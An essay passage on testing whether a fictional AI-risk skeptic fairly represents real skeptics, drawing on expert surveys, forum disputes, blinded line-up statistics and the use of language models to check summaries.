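Experts' estimates of the danger are easy to find but don't help much with the list. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives estimates from 0% (Yann LeCun) to almost 100% (Yudkowsky), with Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano at about 50%. Suppose four things must go wrong in turn for AI to destroy us. One skeptic gives them chances of 2%, 80%, 80% and 80%, and another gives 80%, 80%, 80% and 2%. Both arrive at about 1%, but the first doubts the trouble will start and the second expects people to stop it at the end, so an author would have to write them differently.

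Interviews are a better source because people give their reasons. In early 2022 the researcher Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI experts about their views on AI risk and later published transcripts.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). He found two camps, one that sees AI as a controllable tool and one that sees it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% of the experts agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that gaining power helps with almost any goal. The least concerned experts knew the least about such ideas.

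An author could cite Field's survey to defend an ignorant skeptic, and many real skeptics probably are a little ignorant of the case they reject. But the survey can't show that ignorance makes people unconcerned, because people who find the subject unconvincing may not bother to read about it. Some skeptics also know the arguments well, so the list needs their objections too.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, are two real skeptics. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that AI will spread slowly, as electricity did, because organisations take a long time to change how they work. They think people can keep control with familiar methods, such as monitoring a system and limiting what it can access. They also doubt that a system with real power would follow its orders so literally that it caused a disaster, because such a system would have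 failed at smaller jobs before it got that power.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, published in March 2024, is useful because its skeptics had to argue with believers. In the spring of 2023 the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The skeptics, mostly people who had done very well in forecasting contests, put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and might change somebody's mind. They expected one of the best questions to close only about one percentage point of the gap, and neither group moved much towards the other during the study.

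The two groups' estimates for the next thousand years, however, were close. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity, and the concerned group gave 40%. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) also points out that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe on that timescale. A character who insists that AI could never hurt anyone therefore doesn't represent these skeptics, and neither does one who changes his mind after a single conversation.

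Other objections appear in online arguments. Yarrow Bouchard argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that language models won't lead to AGI, and that nobody can tell how long it will take to discover their successor. Byrnes, in *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, answered that he had skipped most of her post as off-topic, because he doesn't think language models will scale to AGI either. Byrnes still worries about AI, and he and Bouchard disagree about how long a successor would take, so an invented skeptic who raises only the first half of her objection hasn't yet disagreed with him.

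Some doubts about AI risk arguments now come from people who are alarmed about AI. In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, warned of grave dangers from AI but rejected the argument that powerful systems will inevitably seek power. One of his reasons was that models pick up many humanlike motives from their training text instead of pursuing one narrow goal.

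A short list drawn from these sources might look like this.

| Objection | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| People can keep AI under control, as they do with other tools. | Narayanan and Kapoor; one of the two camps in Field's survey |
| AI will change the world slowly, because organisations do. | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| A system that badly misread its orders would fail small jobs before anyone trusted it with large ones. | Narayanan and Kapoor |
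| Language models won't become AGI, and nobody knows when a successor will arrive. | Bouchard |
| A catastrophe is possible, but it is much likelier to take centuries than decades. | Skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute study |
| That countless bad goals would fit the training doesn't show that a system will get one. | Belrose and Pope |
| Systems trained on human writing acquire many humanlike motives, so they needn't seek power. | Amodei |

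Someone else would choose different objections, and seven is too few for a serious count. The list also doesn't show how many people hold each one. A character might voice six of the seven and miss the one most skeptics consider decisive, so a careful reader would report which objections are missing as well as the score.

#### Lists go out of date

Gates held the interviews before ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so some of the interviewees' doubts concern systems that now look primitive. Bouchard noticed that many effective altruists began to take AGI in the near future much more seriously after ChatGPT. AI researchers in general seem to have made their forecasts earlier too. Field cites a survey by AI Impacts, a research group, in which the median expert expected AI to outperform humans by 2061. In the group's 2023 survey, the median answer to a similar question was 2047.

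A skeptic in a 2017 dialogue who says that thinking machines are a century away may therefore have been a fair portrayal at the time. But a reader who wants to know whether AI is dangerous needs a current list of objections, because refuting the doubts of 2017 doesn't answer Amodei's. The same dialogue can cover five of the six objections on an older list and only two of the eight on a current one, and that wouldn't be the author's fault.

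#### A worked example

Zack M. Davis's 2023 dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* opens with a pessimist, Doomimir, lamenting that nobody has made any progress on getting AI to do what people want. An optimist, Simplicia, disagrees. She says that making AI obey people's intentions can't be cleanly separated from making it capable, and shows Doomimir an exchange in which GPT-4 accepts correction. Doomimir replies that the model is only playing a role, and that nobody ever doubted an advanced AI would understand human values. Simplicia answers that a simulated agent is still an agent, and that language models solve problems by following patterns of human reasoning.

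These two short speeches contain three claims that a reader can trace.

- Progress in capability brings progress in obedience. A couple of weeks earlier, the researcher Matthew Barnett had argued that GPT-4's grasp of human values was evidence against some older worries at MIRI. This is close, and Doomimir's reply about understanding is one that Barnett also had to deal with. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about failing small jobs is related, but they published it in 2025, so it can't have been Davis's source.
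- GPT-4 accepts correction. This is an observation, and anyone with access to the model could repeat it.
- Language models work by following human patterns. In March 2023, Quintin Pope had argued against Yudkowsky that systems which learn from similar data should end up more alike than Yudkowsky supposed. That supports Simplicia's claim without being the same claim.

So one objection has a good source and another has a related one, which is respectable for a few lines. The speeches touch on two of the table's seven rows, the one about misreading orders and the one about human writing. Davis set out to discuss what the success of language models implies for alignment, and rows about slow organisations or distant centuries have little to do with that. Perhaps three rows are relevant, and Simplicia covers two of them. The score depends on what Davis claims to settle, so the reader should write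 that down before counting.

Tracing an objection to a source can't show that a character defends it as a real skeptic would. Failing to find a source is also weak evidence that nobody holds the objection, especially if skeptics mostly raise it in conversation.

### Ask the people who hold the view

The person portrayed can often correct a false line faster than a reader could by searching for the error, as Karnofsky did with OpenPhil's remark about current methods. Asking that person before publication is better, because the author can still change the text.

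A correction that Rob Bensinger posted on LessWrong shows how much one question can reveal. He had summarised the views of Will (evidently the philosopher Will MacAskill), who had written a short review of a book on the danger of AI (evidently Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*). Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought the summary was a ridiculous straw man and asked Bensinger what he believed Will's position was.

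Bensinger answered that Will seemed to have some worries but to think that the status quo was basically good, the companies were sensible and alignment was going well. Shlegeris pointed out that Will had called the risk of AI takeover "enormously important" in the review. As Shlegeris understood it, Will put that risk at perhaps 5%, considered this far too high, and thought the companies reckless. Will was more optimistic than Bensinger about what would happen if people handled AI badly. Bensinger thanked Shlegeris and seems to have accepted the correction.

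Shlegeris thought that when someone says things will probably be fine because of some feature of the world, people at MIRI often hear him claim to have a plan that guarantees it. Readers can look for the same mistake in an invented skeptic. If the skeptic says that AI *will* be safe, and real skeptics say that it probably will, the author has made the skeptic much easier to refute, since one possible disaster is enough to refute a guarantee.

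But Shlegeris warned that he wasn't confident he knew exactly what Will thought, and he was less optimistic than Will. A friend or colleague is a reasonable substitute when the person is dead or doesn't reply, but the substitute's corrections may introduce new errors.

An author can also invite corrections from everyone, as Yudkowsky did in December 2025 with *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He cited a time he had immediately conceded a point to Open Philanthropy as evidence that he would listen, but added that he found it hard to think of other cases where the foundation had clearly been right and he had been wrong.

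People answer such invitations with memories as well as documents, and memories conflict. One person, describing the effect of Cotra's forecast, recalled that the foundation had so much influence over grants and jobs that people conformed without being told to. Another, who was around in 2022, said this was very wrong in his experience. Both may have been describing their own circle accurately. Something skeptics wrote in 2021 is better evidence of what they believed then than what anyone remembers now.

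People may also disown a view because it embarrasses them. Shlegeris raised this possibility about the foundation's staff, though he didn't think it was true of them. If people privately held a view and publicly denied it, he wrote, outsiders would have to judge from confusing private evidence. Asking them would then favour the polished version of the view.

With a composite skeptic, the author has to choose whom to ask, and three or four people who don't work together are better than one. Asking them what they would change is more useful than asking whether the character is fair. A friend is likely to say yes out of politeness and an opponent is likely to say no, and neither answer helps the author fix anything. The author can send the skeptic's lines with the other speaker's replies, and ask each person to mark the lines they would never say, rewrite the ones they would say differently,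 and add whatever is missing. Lines that several people strike out for the same reason matter more than complaints about wording.

### Run a blinded line-up

A line-up stops judges from marking a skeptic down because a believer wrote him, and a reader can organise one without the author's help:

1. Someone who won't be a judge copies out the character's case and removes the names, the plot and the other speakers, leaving perhaps 600 words of continuous argument.
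2. Five real skeptics of the same kind each supply a case of similar length on the same question.
3. Sixty other skeptics read all six in a random order. Each picks the one that he thinks an impostor wrote, and marks the sentence that gave it away.

This is Caplan's ratio of one impostor to five real believers, but without his hour of questions.

If all 60 judges guess, each has a one in six chance of picking the impostor, so the impostor gets 10 picks on average. Luck typically moves the number by about three either way. Guessing produces 15 or more picks about 6.5% of the time and 16 or more about 3.4% of the time. By the usual convention, a result is significant if luck would produce it less than 5% of the time, so 16 picks are enough to conclude that the judges were not all guessing.

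If 15 of 60 judges pick out the invented character, that is too few to show that judges can detect it, but it doesn't show that they can't. Guessing would produce 10 picks on average, and the result fits a true detection rate of anything from about 15% to 38%. Even if judges could really pick out the character a quarter of the time, 57% of trials with 60 judges would produce 15 or fewer picks.

To show that an impostor has passed, the organiser has to decide in advance how much detection to tolerate. Suppose he wants to rule out a true detection rate of 25% or more. With 60 judges, no more than nine could pick the impostor, and even a perfect impostor would stay within that limit only 45% of the time. With 240 judges, the limit rises to 48, and a perfect impostor would stay within it about 93% of the time.

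Finding even 60 judges would be hard. Field found that 78% of his 111 experts agreed that researchers should worry about catastrophic risks, which leaves at most 24 who could be skeptics, and some of those were probably undecided. At that rate, an organiser would need to contact about 270 experts to find 60 judges. The organiser could accept skeptics who aren't experts, but then the five real cases should also come from non-expert skeptics.

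The real entries can also distort the result. Suppose one real skeptic has very odd opinions and draws 30 of the 60 picks, the character gets 12, and the other four real skeptics share the remaining 18, an average of 4.5 each. The character's total is well below 16, yet judges picked it more than twice as often as the average of those four. The organiser should therefore publish all six totals and repeat the line-up with five new skeptics.

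Famous texts cause the opposite error. Many judges will have read Narayanan and Kapoor, and will know an entry is real if they recognise it. If every judge recognises two of the five, each has a one in four chance of guessing the impostor. The character then gets 15 picks on average and reaches 16 about 43% of the time, even if nothing in its lines sounds wrong. Asking five skeptics to write something new mostly prevents this. The organiser can also ask the judges whether they recognised any entries and exclude those who did. The character may be famous too, so judges who know the dialogue also have to be excluded.

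Style is harder to deal with, because a character in a dialogue doesn't talk the way people write essays. Simplicia, for example, addresses Doomimir with a mock-Russian patronymic. Rewriting all six entries plainly would help, provided that the rewriter doesn't know which one is the character's and each real skeptic confirms that the new version still makes his case. Nobody can confirm this for the character. The sentences that the judges marked can help show whether the problem is style or argument. If most judges object to a joke or an old-fashioned phrase, the character's arguments may be fine. If they object to the same premise, the author has probably misunderstood something.

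A reader can test whether the judges are able to spot fakes by running a second line-up with a deliberately crude caricature in the character's place. In the party-politics experiment, the judges couldn't spot the fakes, even though strangers had written them in a few minutes. If the judges miss the caricature too, we learn almost nothing about the character from the fact that it passed.

### Ask a language model

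A language model can read everything a skeptic has published in a few minutes, which makes it an attractive substitute for all of the above. In April 2026, two people tried this on a summary of a real group and reached opposite conclusions.

Someone had asked Bensinger what bad things effective altruists had done about AI risk. He replied on X with three views that he attributed to "Dario and a cluster of Open-Phil-ish people", meaning Dario Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He wrote that they thought AI would soon be vastly superhuman but that good scientists should refuse to speculate about new dangers. He said they expected critics to prove that alignment couldn't be solved, but also expected supporters of an international agreement to prove that governments could cooperate. He also said they wanted worried people to coordinate in playing down their concerns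 to avoid looking like alarmists.

On LessWrong, Shlegeris objected that this was a straw man. He thought the first two views described Anthropic's leaders reasonably well, but not the people who had worked on AI risk at the foundation, such as Karnofsky and Cotra. Another commenter, apparently Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, answered that Bensinger had meant the foundation's current leaders. He added that a few years earlier Cotra had said things more like the first and third views.

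Shlegeris did not remember anything like this and asked ChatGPT to look for it in Cotra's forecast and then in her other writings. He reported that it found nothing. The closest match was her habit of adding caveats, such as asking people not to share the draft widely "in a low bandwidth way".

Habryka read the same output differently. He pointed out that ChatGPT had also written of "clear resonances" with both points, though mostly as caveats and not as direct endorsements. He hadn't expected them to be endorsed directly, because Bensinger had worded the views to expose their contradictions. So he asked ChatGPT to restate the views in neutral language that somebody might accept, and compared the new versions with Cotra's work. This time the first view got "a qualified yes" and the third "a strong yes".

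Much of the disagreement comes from the rewording. Bensinger's third view was that worried people should coordinate to play down their concerns. In the neutral version, they should present their concerns selectively and with discipline, to stay credible and attract allies. Almost anyone who has written for the public could agree with that, including someone who never played anything down. The first view changed less, but "refusing to speculate" became keeping risk assessment close to observable systems. Cotra had written a very long forecast about technology that didn't exist, so the original wording fits her badly.

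One of ChatGPT's examples was a remark by Cotra that making her report look too slick or official might increase interest in building more capable AI. Shlegeris didn't think this supported the original claim as an ordinary reader would understand it. He seems to be right, since worrying that a report might speed up AI is different from trying not to look like an alarmist. Habryka didn't defend the example. He said language models were much worse judges of what someone's writing implied and offered to look for quotations himself, though he was only about 75% confident that they existed in writing. He also said he no longer got this impression from Cotra at all.

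Neither man treated ChatGPT's verdict as final when it went against him. This is sensible, but it suggests the verdicts had little influence. Cotra could have told them more by marking up the three sentences herself.

#### Do labelled summaries have to pass?

Habryka also argued that Bensinger's summary didn't need to pass an ideological Turing test. He thought summaries of other people's views often shouldn't, though the writer should ideally warn readers. Bensinger similarly said that he had never claimed the leaders of the foundation or Anthropic would happily endorse the three points, and that he had phrased them to bring out the flaws he saw. But he apologised for sarcastically putting his criticisms into the summaries, and called part of his wording "needlessly confusing and sloppy".

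Bensinger also wrote in 2022 that what a person believes is a factual question. The two positions are compatible if readers can tell whether a sentence reports someone's belief or gives the critic's own description of it. A critic may fairly say that a company treats its workers as disposable, though no company would put it that way, as long as he doesn't present this as the company's own opinion. But Bensinger introduced his three points as a "set of views", which sounds like a report of what people think.

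*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a LessWrong post about Cotra's forecast, handles this better. It first offers to "put words in both sides' mouths", then has Cotra say that since nobody knows what is going on, we should make some plausible estimates and average them. Readers know that these aren't her words and can check what she wrote. The paraphrase still leaves out Karnofsky's soft upper bound.

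Authors rarely warn readers that they have written an invented skeptic with the flaws they see in real ones. An author who wants to do this could say so in a sentence at the top, but would then have to show elsewhere that real skeptics are committed to what the character says.

#### Using a model for searching

Another commenter begged people to stop treating "I asked Claude or ChatGPT" as an objective third-party review. Companies train these models on biased text and then adjust them for their own purposes. The commenter suggested asking a model the same question many times in different wordings and looking at the spread of answers. That would have immediately shown the effect of Habryka's rewording, though not which wording was fair.

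Models are more useful for the search in the first check. A reader can paste in one objection, without mentioning the dialogue or his own opinion, and ask for published passages that make it, with exact quotations. In a separate conversation he can ask for passages in which the same people reject it. He then has to read each passage in its source, because models sometimes invent quotations and a genuine one may mean something else in context. Once he has read a passage there, it is good evidence even if a model found it. If the model finds nothing, the objection may still be common in places it didn't search.

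A language model is a poor judge in a line-up. ChatGPT did badly in Mastroianni's trial. Newer models may do better, but their training data probably included the best-known dialogues and the complaints in the comments, so a model that picks out Trapaucius may simply have memorized who wrote him.
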